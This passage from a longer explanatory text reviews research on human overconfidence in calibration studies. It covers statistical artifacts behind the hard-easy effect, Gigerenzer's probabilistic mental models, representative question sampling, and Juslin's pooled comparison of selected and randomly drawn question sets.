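$$\text{sd}(f)\times\text{corr}(d,f)<\text{sd}(d)$$

Harder tests tend to look more overconfident whenever mean confidence varies less between tests than accuracy does, because a correlation can't exceed 1. Dawes and Mulford, among others, had noticed that it usually does vary less. But the effect can also appear when confidence varies more. If confidence has a standard deviation of 12 points, accuracy has one of 10, and their correlation is 0.5, then the correlation times the standard deviation of confidence is 6, which is still less than the standard deviation of accuracy.

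To find out how often real judges meet the sufficient condition, Merkle used an error model in which stated confidence equals an accurate internal probability $t$ plus random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The questions on every test come from the same distribution of difficulty, so tests differ only through the draw of questions, the luck of the answers and the errors in stated confidence. For tests of equal length, the two variances are proportional to

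$$\text{var}(d)\propto \text{var}(t)+E[t(1-t)],\qquad \text{var}(f)\propto \text{var}(t)+\sigma^2$$

The term $E[t(1-t)]$ is the average variance that luck adds to a single answer. Both expressions include $\text{var}(t)$, so confidence varies less than accuracy whenever $\sigma^2$ is smaller than $E[t(1-t)]$.

If the internal probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, this threshold is .167. Earlier estimates of the error variance in real data ranged from .015 to .03. As standard deviations, those estimates are about 12 to 17 points and the threshold is about 41 points, on a scale only 50 points wide. Merkle also tried other distributions. The threshold was .145 when many answers clustered at complete ignorance and complete certainty. On a scale from 0% to 100%, it was .089 even for a test where people knew that most of the statements were false. It fell to .03 only when people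 were nearly certain about every question, and a researcher would learn little from their confidence on such a test.

These calculations don't account for the limits of the confidence scale, so Merkle also ran simulations that kept confidence within those limits by adding the error to the log-odds. The hard-easy effect appeared in all but 146 of 353,495 simulated data sets, and the exceptions all came from the most extreme distributions of difficulty.

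A perfect judge has no response error, so the overconfidence score on each test depends only on luck, rising when the judge gets fewer answers right than expected. At the other extreme, Merkle describes an undergraduate who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes and states confidence without regard to the questions. The student's confidence is uncorrelated with accuracy, and the hard-easy effect appears again. Merkle concluded that researchers can't use the presence of the effect to tell good judges from bad ones or to support one theory of confidence over another.

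Gigerenzer and colleagues had pointed to four apparent exceptions, from two earlier studies, in which people were more overconfident on the easier of two tests. Merkle replied that two tests are too few to estimate a covariance reliably. Overconfidence can be higher on the easier of two tests even when the trend across many tests is clearly for it to fall as tests get easier.

The proof concerns the sign of the slope, however, and the size may still be informative. Suppose a perfect judge takes tests whose true difficulty varies, with an average accuracy of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 points between tests. Luck produces a slope of about −0.5 when each test has 20 questions, but only about −0.03 when each has 500. A steep slope across long tests that differ in true difficulty would therefore need an explanation other than luck.

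### Measuring difficulty on separate questions

Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, argued that common analyses mix psychological effects with statistical ones that are inevitable if judgments are imperfect. They introduced a method that keeps the same lucky or unlucky answers from affecting the measures of both difficulty and overconfidence. The researcher splits the questions on each topic into two halves, then uses one half to measure the topic's difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence. The researcher can also swap the halves and repeat the calculation.

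Whether the judge who always states 75% got 50% or 90% right on the first ten questions, the expected accuracy on the second ten is 75%, because luck on one half does not carry over to the other. The expected overconfidence score on the second ten is therefore zero, and the slope disappears. When Klayman and colleagues applied the method to eight topics of general knowledge, they no longer found a significant hard-easy effect. As of 2000, Juslin and colleagues knew of no other study that had controlled for shared luck, and they used the method in their own review of pooled data.

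Splitting the questions leaves fewer to measure difficulty, so the effect may be real even if the result is not significant. If half the variation in the first-half scores is luck, a true slope of −0.4 will appear as about −0.2. The method also leaves two of the other causes in place. People still can't state a confidence below 50%, and someone who misjudges their knowledge of opera will do so on both halves.

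Researchers can also keep luck from affecting both measured difficulty and measured overconfidence, without splitting the test, by defining difficulty before anyone answers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did this in 1980, so shared luck can't have been the only cause of the hard-easy effect in their study.

### Why noise doesn't explain the average gap

These artifacts make overconfidence appear to rise with test difficulty, but they don't necessarily produce an average gap between confidence and accuracy. Luck cancels out over many tests, unless someone selects the tests with low scores. In the 200-question and ten-subject examples, regression leaves mean confidence equal to mean accuracy. The ends of the scale can produce an average gap if most of the tests are hard, but the gap is small at the error level that Juslin and colleagues estimated.

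In the 1977 general-knowledge data, the simulated slope of −0.22 accounts for only 2 or 3 of the 8.6 points of overconfidence. In an experiment by Brenner and colleagues, 39 people predicted how Stanford students with certain personality profiles had answered a questionnaire. Their confidence averaged 72.1% and their accuracy 59.6%, a difference of 12.5 points, of which the simulated slope predicts about 3. These predictions are rough because the error variance may differ between groups of people. But most of the overconfidence in both studies seems to need another explanation, such as the choice of questions or a bias in the answerers.

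A good fit between an error model and the data doesn't rule out bias either. Merkle points out that the error term can produce the same pattern as several systematic biases, including people's tendency to neglect evidence for the answer they didn't choose. The estimates of .015 to .03 probably contain some bias as well as noise, so the few points attributed to the ends of the scale may be partly due to bias.

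### Insensitivity to difficulty as a real fault

Some psychologists reply that the slope itself can reflect a fault in judgment. If accuracy falls from 85% on one test to 65% on another while mean confidence falls only from 80% to 70%, the person has not adjusted enough to the harder test. If the same pattern appears on new questions, luck can't explain it, and anyone who relies on the person's confidence will be misled.

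Brenner and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a lawyer who tells clients they have a 99% chance of winning. If the lawyer wins only 75% of those cases, the clients have reason to be upset, even if part of the gap comes from how the lawyer uses the scale. In calibration experiments, researchers explicitly tell participants what the percentages mean, and in several experiments they paid participants according to how well they followed those instructions.

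Merkle accepts that insensitivity to difficulty could be a valid explanation, since one definition of insensitivity is that confidence varies less than accuracy. But that definition describes the data without explaining why people adjust their confidence too little. The effect can also occur without insensitivity, as when confidence varies more than accuracy but follows it poorly. Merkle argues that researchers can test a proposed cause, such as neglect of the unchosen answer, only with experiments designed to change that cause.

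In 1987, Arkes and colleagues gave participants a few especially tough questions at the start of a test and told them how they had done, which reduced their overconfidence. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) suggest that the feedback led people to expect more tricky questions in the rest of the test. Random error alone does not explain why feedback would change people's confidence.

People may also be more sensitive to difficulty than their judgments of single questions suggest. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that participants could estimate fairly accurately how many questions they had answered correctly on tests of varying difficulty. Merkle takes this to suggest that people judge a whole test better than its individual questions, and notes that the finding fits theories in which choosing an answer and stating confidence in it are separate mental processes.

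## Experiments comparing randomly drawn with hand-picked questions

Statistical noise explains only a few points of the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers can measure how much of the gap comes from the choice of questions by giving the same people a random sample of questions and a hand-picked set. When Gigerenzer and colleagues did this with students in West Germany, overconfidence was between −1 and +4 points on the random questions and about 14 to 16 points on the hand-picked ones.

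### Brunswik's representative design

The method goes back to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1940s. In one of his studies, an experimenter stopped a graduate student at random intervals during her normal day, outdoors, at home and in the laboratory, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever had caught her eye. Brunswik argued that people judge size by relying on the natural connections between variables such as size, distance and colour. Most vision researchers would have preferred to control these variables in a dark room, which he said destroys the connections.

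Brunswik called the alternative "representative design". Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, define it as drawing experimental materials at random from the environment, or creating materials that preserve its properties. Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard because they sampled their participants carefully but generalised from whatever tasks they happened to choose.

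Brunswik had no evidence that the sampling of tasks affects results, according to Hoffrage and Hertwig in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* Later researchers found some. In a 1978 study, livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. Their ratings seemed to depend on at least nine of eleven features when they read descriptions that combined the features artificially, but on fewer than three when they saw photographs of eight pigs. However, eight pigs are too few to reveal a weak influence.

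In 1997, Anders Winman found a clearer difference in hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after learning an answer that one would have known it. He told people the correct answers to general-knowledge questions and asked what they would have chosen if they hadn't been told. The bias appeared on 42% of the hand-picked questions and 29% of the randomly drawn ones.

### From a clue to a stated confidence

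Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory of probabilistic mental models combines Brunswik's idea with an account of how people arrive at a level of confidence. The theory applies to quick judgments, not long reflection.

Someone asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants first searches their memory for a direct answer. If they recall that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000, they choose Bonn with 100% confidence. They can also settle a question by ruling out an option. For example, someone who knows that Polish cars carry the letters PL can rule out Poland and work out that a car marked P comes from Portugal. Memory sometimes fails, so some answers given with certainty are wrong. The theory has to include these memory errors because question selection alone can't make a calibrated answerer wrong at 100% confidence.

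A person who can't answer the question from memory thinks of a reference class, a familiar set of things that includes both options, such as all German cities. The reference class determines which clues are useful. Knowing whether a city has a Bundesliga team helps in comparing the sizes of German cities, but not those of Hyderabad and Islamabad.

The person then tries the clues one at a time, starting with the most valid. A clue works only if the person knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. For Heidelberg and Bonn, the football clue fails because neither city has a Bundesliga team. Several others fail too: neither city is a state capital, for example, and the person has heard of both. Eventually the person reaches a clue that separates them, which is that Bonn is the capital of West Germany. They choose Bonn, stop searching, and state the clue's validity as their confidence.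 If $a$ is the chosen city, $b$ the other one and $R$ the reference class,

$$\text{confidence} = P(a \text{ is larger} \mid a \text{ has the feature and } b \text{ lacks it};\ R)$$

For the football clue among cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, this is .91. If no clue works, the person guesses and says 50%.

On this account, people are well calibrated if the validities they have learned match the real ones in the reference class and the test questions preserve those validities. Gigerenzer and colleagues called the first condition a bold assumption, but they cited evidence that people almost automatically register how often things occur. A random sample of questions tests this assumption, because people who have learned the wrong validities should be miscalibrated even when nobody has slanted the questions.

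The theory competes with the view that people are overconfident because they overlook evidence against their chosen answer. In a 1980 experiment, participants wrote down a reason against their answer before stating their confidence. If people normally overlook such reasons, writing one down should have reduced their overconfidence substantially, but it fell by only about 2 points. Gigerenzer and colleagues explained the small effect by arguing that people looking for a clue against their answer may first find another clue that supports it, so the search should raise confidence about as often as it lowers it.

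### The wine taster and the trick bottles

The researchers illustrated their main prediction with two colleagues, K and O, both expert wine tasters. K likes to give O a bottle from K's cellar, on condition that O guesses where the grapes grew. O knows how wines from Portugal and South Africa usually taste, and can name a region with some confidence. But K sometimes picks an unusual bottle to test O's limits. O knows this, so O expects to be right less often in the long run than O's confidence in each guess implies.

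If K switches to a random selection of French red wines without telling O, O's confidence in each guess should match O's accuracy. But O still expects trick bottles, so O will underestimate the total number of correct guesses.

People who take quizzes are in the same position as O. According to the theory, their confidence in a single answer comes from what they know about cities, while their estimate of their total score comes from their experience with earlier tests. On a typical quiz, they should therefore be overconfident about single answers but estimate their total accurately. On randomly drawn questions, their confidence in single answers should be accurate and their estimated total too low.

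### City pairs against quiz questions

In the first experiment, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered two sets of questions. For the random set, the researchers drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The hand-picked set consisted of 50 general-knowledge questions from a 1982 study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

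The researchers developed parts of the theory only after this experiment, so they ran a second one to test those parts independently. They gave the same kind of quiz to 97 new students, using 210 pairs from a new random draw of 21 cities. This time they explained what good calibration means. In both experiments, participants also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

| | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score | Estimated correct |
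|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 | 53% |
| Experiment 1, hand-picked quiz | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 | 51% |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | +2.8 | 64% |
| Experiment 2, hand-picked quiz | 56.2% | 71.6% | +15.4 | 52% |

In both experiments, accuracy was about 19 points lower on the quiz than on the city pairs, but confidence was only 4 to 7 points lower. When students in the first experiment said they were certain, they were right 90.8% of the time on the city pairs and 72.4% of the time on the quiz.

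Students were not perfectly calibrated on the random set. In the first experiment, they were underconfident when they stated low percentages and overconfident when they stated high ones, and the two errors cancelled out. Random error in stated confidence would produce the same pattern. In the second experiment, 60 of the 97 students were overconfident on the random set, compared with 92 on the quiz. Some real overconfidence may therefore remain, but chance in the draw of cities could also produce a few points of apparent overconfidence. All the students in an experiment answered questions about the same cities, so adding more students would not have averaged out an unlucky draw.

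The researchers also checked whether the confidence scale was responsible for the overconfidence. Someone who expects a trick question might want to state less than 50% confidence, but the usual scale starts at 50%. In the second experiment, half the participants could use the full range from 0% to 100%, but they went below 50% on only 1.1% of their answers. Their overconfidence was 14.4 points on the quiz and 3.7 on the city pairs, compared with 16.4 and 1.8 for participants using the usual scale.

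Two common remedies for overconfidence had little effect in the first experiment. Warning students that most people overestimate their knowledge didn't change their confidence. Offering a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance increased overconfidence by 3.6 points on average, perhaps because students weren't told what counted as best. The choice of questions had a far larger effect than either remedy, although critics soon objected that the random questions were also much easier.

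### Overconfidence on a matched set of city questions

The two sets also differed in subject, since the quiz covered a wide range of topics. To see whether this mattered, the researchers worked out the percentage of students who had answered each quiz question correctly, then picked 50 of the 300 city questions whose percentages matched. The students looked overconfident on these 50 questions, though they were calibrated on the full set. Their calibration curve fell well below the diagonal, as it had on the quiz.

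This comparison is partly circular because the researchers used the same answers to pick the questions and to measure accuracy. Reducing accuracy on the city questions from about 72% to 53% multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 0.44, which is the retention ratio for the whole set. If the ratio is the same at every confidence level, a calibrated student will be right on only about 80% of the answers they give with 90% confidence.

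Some of the selected questions may have had low scores by luck. Juslin and colleagues warn that matching questions from two sets of unequal difficulty can itself produce regression effects. But with 80 students, the percentage correct on a question that half would normally get right has a standard error of about 6 points, so luck probably accounts for only a small part of the result. The researchers could have removed this effect by using half of the students' answers to choose the questions and the other half to measure overconfidence.

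Students gave many wrong answers to the hard city questions with high confidence. They could have known that they were guessing, so the selection of questions did not make their overconfidence inevitable.

The matched set therefore shows that selection is enough to create overconfidence in a subject where people are otherwise calibrated. It doesn't prove that selection caused the overconfidence on the quiz, because the students may have been overconfident about general knowledge however the questions were chosen. Testing this would require a random sample of general-knowledge questions, and nobody has defined a population to draw one from.

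### What people expect their total score to be

The estimates of total score roughly matched the theory's predictions. In the first experiment, students estimated their score after every 50 questions. Their estimates were too low by an average of about one question on the quiz and about nine on the city pairs, where 71 of the 80 students underestimated their scores. One student estimated 28, 30, 23, 25, 23 and 23 for the six blocks of city pairs, when the actual scores were 40, 38, 40, 36, 35 and 32.

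Students estimated that they had answered about 25 of 50 questions correctly on the quiz and 27 on the city pairs, but the actual averages were 26 and 36. Their accurate average on the quiz doesn't show that they kept track of how well they were doing, because anyone who expects to get about half the questions right on any test will look accurate when the average is 53%. These results fit the theory, in which expectations come from earlier tests. But they weaken Merkle's suggestion that people judge a whole test better than its individual questions, since on the city pairs students' confidence in single answers was much closer to the truth than their estimates of the total. Students in the second experiment adjusted more to the easier set, underestimating their scores by only about six questions.

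Another result from the first experiment fits the theory less well. After the last question, students estimated what percentage of their answers had been right at each confidence level. Together, these estimates imply an overall score of 65%, while their estimates after each block imply about 53%. The actual score was 69%. If both kinds of estimate came from the same experience of tricky tests, they should have agreed more closely. Gigerenzer and colleagues acknowledged that the estimates by confidence level were less pessimistic than they had expected.

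Interviews after the second experiment help explain why people's expectations about the test don't lower their confidence in each answer. Sixty-seven students had estimated that fewer than 100% of their "100% certain" answers were right. Most said they had been certain of each answer but knew some would turn out wrong, and couldn't tell which ones to change.

The students could have allowed for a slanted test without knowing which questions were misleading. Someone who expects a test with a retention ratio of 0.5 should say 82% where they would otherwise say 90%. The students did not adjust, even when the researchers warned them. According to the theory, this is because their confidence came only from their knowledge of cities, but by the standard in the instructions, failing to adjust is still a mistake. Overconfidence on a hand-picked test can therefore reflect both slanted questions and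 a failure to allow for the slant.

Gigerenzer and colleagues questioned whether overconfidence is a mistake. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to long-run frequencies, so confidence in a single answer can't violate the laws of probability. This argument is weaker for the team's second experiment, because the instructions defined confidence as a frequency of right answers.

### Letting participants choose the questions

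The 1991 quiz was ready-made, so the experiments could not show how its questions came to be misleading. Peter Juslin addressed this in a 1994 study by asking some participants to choose questions that would test people's knowledge. Koriat (2017) describes the design in *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items that Tend to Produce Mostly Wrong Answers?* Participants were strongly overconfident on the chosen questions but showed no overconfidence on questions drawn at random from the same reference class.

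Juslin and colleagues later reported that accuracy on the random sets in this study and the 1991 experiments was between 70% and 80%, with overconfidence close to zero. Another study by Juslin, from 1991, drew random questions from several subject areas and found a similar overall result.

Juslin's design avoids the circularity of the matched set because the selectors were looking for questions that would test knowledge well, not for questions with low scores. Their choices still produced overconfidence. This supports the claim that people who set questions in the ordinary way favour misleading ones without intending to.

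### Questions that most people get wrong

If selectors can find misleading questions without trying, test-takers might be able to recognise them too. Koriat investigated this using what he calls consensually wrong questions, which most people answer wrongly. In a well-known example from 1977, only 4.8% of participants correctly chose Africa over South America as the producer of three-quarters of the world's cacao.

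On most questions, people are more confident when they are right. But on consensually wrong questions, which most people answer incorrectly, Koriat found that people who chose the wrong answer were more confident than those who chose the right one. In one study, participants who bet on their answers lost money by placing large bets on wrong ones. Pairs who discussed these questions were even less accurate than individuals.

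Koriat's 2017 experiments tested whether a warning would help people identify deceptive questions. In the first, 20 students at the University of Haifa saw 40 pairs of irregular lines and 40 pairs of shapes, and judged which line was longer or which shape had the larger area. For 23 of the 80 pairs, most participants in an earlier group had chosen the wrong answer. The students first predicted what most people would choose. Koriat then warned them that some pairs were deceptive and asked them to identify those pairs.

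The students couldn't tell which pairs were deceptive. They labelled 53% of the consensually wrong pairs deceptive, but also 51% of the others. Yet they were good at predicting the popular choice. They expected most people to choose the correct option only 19% of the time on the consensually wrong pairs, compared with 79% on the rest. The illusion therefore affected new participants in the same way, so luck in the first group's answers can't explain why these pairs had low scores. The students were about 2 points less confident in their deceptiveness judgments on the consensually wrong pairs, which is too small a difference to help much.

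Koriat's explanation is that a misleading question triggers the same thought process as an ordinary one. Participants in a later experiment also failed to identify misleading general-knowledge questions until Koriat told them the correct answers. This may explain how Juslin's selectors and other quiz-writers identify misleading questions, since anyone who can see the answer can notice that it is surprising. People could also recognise deceptive problems where a quick intuitive answer is wrong and careful analysis gives the right one.

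Researchers can choose misleading materials without noticing. In 1980, Robyn Dawes asked people which of two tones was longer. They were almost perfectly calibrated when the second tone was longer and very overconfident when the first was. Gigerenzer and colleagues pointed out that the more recent of two tones generally seems longer, so half the experiment had tested people on an illusion.

Misleading questions may not account for all overconfidence. The 1977 researchers also found extreme overconfidence, such as odds above 50 to 1, on questions they didn't consider deceptive. It was much rarer on those questions, but they still took it as evidence against attributing the effect to misleading questions.

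### Different populations, different overconfidence

A random sample represents only the population it is drawn from, and researchers have to decide what that population includes. Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, reports experiments from the late 1980s and early 1990s that show how much this decision can matter.

In one experiment, 56 participants, mainly students in Konstanz, compared cities randomly drawn from the 75 largest in West Germany and the 75 largest in the United States. They got about 76% of the questions right for both countries but were more confident about the German cities. Their overconfidence score was +3.8 for the German cities and −3.7 for the American ones. Random sampling kept both scores near zero.

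A larger difference appeared when Hoffrage changed the number of cities from which the questions were drawn. Sixty students in Salzburg, Austria, compared the populations of American cities. Twenty of them saw completely random pairs, drawn from the 75 largest cities for ten students and from the 32 largest for the other ten.

| Population | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
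| 75 largest US cities | 72.3% | 70.7% | −1.6 |
| 32 largest US cities | 61.5% | 73.6% | +12.1 |

Both sets were random samples from a defined population, but students were overconfident on only one. Although each group had only ten students, Hoffrage found a similar difference among the other 40 students, for whom the computer controlled the mix of familiar and unfamiliar cities. Their overconfidence was 9 to 10 points for the 32 largest cities and between −2 and 0 for the 75 largest.

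Clues to a city's size are less valid in the smaller set of cities. When students had heard of only one city in a pair, they usually chose it as the larger. That city was larger in 77% of such pairs among the 75 largest cities, but in only 69% among the 32 largest. Leaving out the smaller cities removes many pairs that differ greatly in size, where familiarity is a good guide. It also leaves a higher proportion of familiar cities, which may be why confidence rose as accuracy fell.

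The validity of the clues in the 1991 theory also depends on the population cut-off. Hoffrage and Hertwig calculated that the validity of the football clue falls from about 90% among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants to 65% among those with more than 300,000. The validity of another clue, whether a city has an intercity railway station, falls from 77% to zero. They note that Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting did not know this when they designed their experiments.

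The data fit two interpretations. One is that the Austrian students had learned clue validities from a wide range of cities, so restricting the test to the largest ones was another form of selection. The other is that they should have noticed that the cities were all large and adjusted their confidence. A random sample can show whether the test was slanted or the answerer was overconfident only if its population resembles the one from which the answerer learned, and nobody knows exactly what that population includes.

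## Random samples that were also hard, and the pooled review of 2000

In the first experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, students answered about 72% of the random city questions correctly and only 53% of the quiz questions. People tend to look more overconfident on harder sets, so overconfidence may have disappeared on the random questions just because they were easier. Griffin and Tversky raised this objection in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992, reprinted 2002) and tested it with hard questions that were also randomly chosen.

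### Randomly paired American states

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky drew pairs of US states at random, such as Alabama and Colorado. They asked participants which state had the larger population, the higher voting rate or the higher level of education, and how confident they were in each answer. Participants got 68% of the population questions right, 51% of the voting questions and 49% of the education questions.

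Brenner and colleagues report that participants were significantly overconfident on all three. Mean confidence on the population questions was 75%, which gives an overconfidence score of +7. The scores for voting and education were higher, so mean confidence must have been above about 58% for voting and 56% for education, although people did no better than chance on either.

Brenner and colleagues concluded that two predictions of the 1991 theory had failed. If people's confidence matches the validity of their clues, as the theory holds, a random sample of questions should produce no overconfidence, however hard it is, and overconfidence should not rise with difficulty from one random sample to another. A defender of the theory could reply that most people have had little chance to learn which clues predict a state's voting rate. But then the participants should have rated their confidence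 at 50% more often, and the theory would apply only to subjects that people know well.

The three results are not equally strong evidence. In the simulation by Juslin and colleagues, response error alone produced a score of about +6 at 50% correct but only about +2 at 68% correct. Response error therefore explains less of the +7 on the population questions, even though the other two subjects had higher scores.

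### The strength and weight of evidence

Griffin and Tversky attributed overconfidence to how people judge evidence. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, uses the example of a letter of recommendation. Its warmth is the strength of the evidence, and the writer's credibility is the weight. People focus mainly on strength, so a glowing letter from someone who barely knows the candidate makes them too confident.

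Strength and weight are easy to separate in problems about chance. Suppose a bag is equally likely to hold 60% red and 40% blue balls or the reverse, and someone draws balls from it, putting each one back. If they draw four red and one blue, the probability that the bag is mostly red is 77%. It is also 77% if they draw ten red and seven blue, because red leads by three in both samples. But the first sample is 80% red and the second is 59% red, so a person who goes by the proportion will be more confident after the first. In Griffin and Tversky's experiments, people were overconfident when a small sample had an extreme proportion and underconfident when a large sample had a moderate one.

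This could produce a hard-easy effect without any selection of questions. On hard questions, people may form a strong impression from poor evidence. Someone might think of a famous university and feel sure that its state is well educated, though one university is weak evidence about a whole population. On easy questions, people may have plenty of evidence that only moderately favors one answer, and underestimate how reliable it is. In *Decision Under Conflict*, a later report on the same research, Tversky (1992) offered the theory as an explanation of why difficulty affects overconfidence.

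In another of their experiments, students who did not know each other talked for five minutes and then played a game in which each could cooperate with the other or try to exploit them. Before playing, each student predicted their own choices under ten sets of payoffs and the other person's choices under another ten. They were about equally confident in both, at 84% for themselves and 83% for the other person, but were right 81% of the time about themselves and 68% about the other person, giving overconfidence scores of +3 and +15. Tversky attributes the higher score to the students having formed a strong impression of a stranger from very little evidence.

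The theory is harder to test on general knowledge because, as Tversky acknowledges, evidence outside of chance problems often does not divide neatly into strength and weight. Unless researchers measure the two separately, they can describe almost any overconfident answer as a strong impression based on weak evidence.

### What random sampling can and cannot remove

By the mid-1990s, Peter Juslin and two colleagues had summarised about 25 sets of results, all from randomly sampled questions. People were well calibrated on average. But Brenner and colleagues pointed out that all five sets with accuracy of 65% or less showed overconfidence, averaging 7 points, and all four with accuracy above 78% showed underconfidence, averaging 5. They knew of no evidence that random sampling reduced overconfidence by more than would be expected from the questions being easier.

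David Budescu, Thomas Wallsten and W. T. Au published another study with hard questions in 1997. Juslin and colleagues count it among the studies that found overconfidence and that other researchers took as evidence against the 1991 theory. It was also one of the few in which the researchers corrected for random error in stated confidence.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied to Gigerenzer's wider claim that many biases in judgment disappear under better-designed tests. They accepted that deliberately choosing difficult or surprising questions can create spurious overconfidence, but denied that random sampling is enough to eliminate it. They also doubted that anyone could define a representative set of questions about politics or baseball. A researcher who defines the population as pairs of US states still has to decide whether to ask about their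 size or their voting rates, and in Griffin and Tversky's study accuracy differed by 17 points between the two.

Both groups of critics pointed to overconfidence in real-world judgments, such as forecasts of recessions, medical diagnoses and predictions of how bridge games will turn out, where no quiz-writer has picked the questions. These cases can still be selected in other ways. Doctors, for example, mostly see people who feel ill, but nobody picks those patients because doctors tend to misdiagnose them.

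Brenner and colleagues' own experiment offers a further argument against trick questions as the explanation for overconfidence. Stanford students predicted how people with certain personality profiles had answered a questionnaire. The researchers had chosen the questions to cover a wide range of activities and attitudes. Some participants estimated the percentage of people with a profile who had given each answer, instead of their confidence about one person, and they were just as overconfident. For one of the two profiles, the average estimate was too high on 87% of the 78 questions, which is too many for a handful of misleading questions to explain.

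The experiment also supports the idea that people rely too much on the strength of evidence. Participants' predictions closely matched another group's judgments of which answer best suited each profile, with correlations of .96 and .89, but correlated only .48 and .55 with the real answers. People who had not seen any profile estimated how students in general would answer, and their estimates correlated more strongly with the real answers, at .61 and .75. The participants would therefore have predicted more accurately by ignoring the profile and relying on what they knew about their fellow students. When the experiment was repeated in Tel Aviv with $20 prizes for the five most accurate participants, mean confidence was 77% and accuracy was 57%.

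Kahneman and Tversky saw less disagreement about why people can be overconfident in single answers and yet underestimate their total score. In Ruth May's study of psychology students, 72% of answers were right, mean confidence was 81%, and the students estimated that they had got 63% right. Kahneman and Tversky distinguish an inside view, based on the details of one case, from an outside view, based on how often similar cases turn out well. People mostly take the inside view when they judge a single answer. Their account resembles the 1991 explanation that the two judgments draw on different experience. The two sides did disagree about whether overconfidence in single answers is a mistake, as Kahneman and Tversky maintained.

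### The pooled comparison of 130 samples

One pair of question sets could not separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty. Juslin and colleagues therefore pooled all the results available to them in June 1998 from two-alternative general knowledge questions with a confidence scale from 50% to 100%. They left out results that an experimental treatment, such as a warning or a change of mood, had significantly affected. This gave them 95 selected samples and 35 representative ones, each with different participants.

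| | Selected samples | Representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score | +9 | +1 |
| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 10 | 3 |

People were equally confident on both kinds of sample, but their accuracy was 8 points lower on the selected ones. The 1991 theory predicts this if people use the same clues for both and the clues fail more often on selected questions. The scores for representative samples averaged only 3 points in size, ignoring whether they were positive or negative, so their low average was not just a result of large scores cancelling out. The 95% margin of error on each mean score was about 2 points.

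The drop from 72% to 64% correct corresponds to a retention ratio of about 0.7. The same drop would occur if question-setters kept every question that people would get wrong but only about seven in ten of those that people would get right. This slant is mild, and question-setters could produce it without realising by preferring surprising facts.

Juslin and colleagues also proposed a test for a general bias towards overconfidence. Noise alone can make people look overconfident on sets where they get less than 75% right, so the best evidence for a bias would be overconfidence on easier sets. The researchers found no study with a representative sample, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. This counts against a large bias, but a bias of a few points could still exist, because the same noise lowers overconfidence scores on easy sets and could hide it.

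### Selected and representative samples of equal difficulty

Comparing the averages doesn't resolve Griffin and Tversky's objection, because the selected samples were harder. People got less than 70% right on 64 of the 95 selected samples, but on only 12 of the 35 representative ones. Juslin and colleagues compared these 12 representative samples with 29 selected samples that matched them in accuracy to two decimal places. People got 65% right in both groups. The overconfidence score was +10 on the selected samples and +5 on the representative ones, again with margins of about 2 points.

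Across all the samples, random sampling removes about 8 of the 9 points of overconfidence, but on hard sets it removes only about half. The overall reduction is larger because most random samples are not very hard, and underconfidence on the easy ones offsets overconfidence on the hard ones. Griffin and Tversky were right that hard random samples produce overconfidence. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why overconfidence differs between random and non-random samples, because a 5-point difference remains when difficulty is equal.

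Accuracy was equal on the matched samples, so those 5 points reflect a difference in mean confidence, which must have been about 75% on the selected samples and 70% on the representative ones. When a random sample was hard, people seem to have noticed some of the difficulty and become less sure. They seem to have noticed less of it on the selected samples, as we would expect if more of those questions were misleading.

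Matching on accuracy may also understate the effect of selection. Choosing misleading questions creates overconfidence by lowering accuracy, so a comparison at equal accuracy counts that part of the effect as difficulty. Response error probably also adds 2 or 3 points to both overconfidence scores at this level of accuracy. That would leave about 7 points to explain on the selected samples and 2 on the representative ones, and selection could account for most of the 7.

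However, both figures have a margin of error of 2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 points. Some representative samples may also have fallen into the hard group because they happened to include unusually many exceptions, which would inflate their overconfidence scores. This would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is, but Juslin and colleagues expected the effect to be very small.

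### What remained of the hard-easy effect

Overconfidence still fell as accuracy rose among the representative samples. The slope was −.53, so people looked 5.3 points less overconfident for each 10-point rise in accuracy. The fitted line ran from +12 at 50% correct to −14 at 100%. The line for the selected samples was steeper, running from +20 to −17.

When Juslin and colleagues plotted overconfidence against mean confidence instead of accuracy, the slope did not differ significantly from zero for either representative or selected samples. Overconfidence stayed around zero in representative samples and higher in selected ones, whatever the mean confidence. But mean confidence varied little between samples, with a standard deviation of 4 points, so a moderate slope would have been hard to detect.

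The researchers then corrected for two of the artifacts that make people look overconfident on hard tests: the ends of the confidence scale, and luck that affects both accuracy and the overconfidence score. They had the necessary raw data only for 17 representative samples from their own laboratory.

| Correction | Slope | 95% margin | Variation in overconfidence explained by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
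| None | −.63 | ±.31 | 51% |
| Ends of the scale | −.41 | ±.31 | 31% |
| Shared luck | −.42 | ±.27 | 23% |
| Both | −.20 | ±.27 | 6% |

To correct for the ends of the scale, Juslin and colleagues subtracted the slope of −.22 that response error alone had produced in their simulation. To correct for shared luck, they used the split-half method of Klayman and colleagues. After both corrections, the line ran from +3 at 50% correct to −6 at 100%, and the slope was no longer significant. They concluded that these results, if correct, refute Griffin and Tversky's theory, because so little of the hard-easy effect remained.

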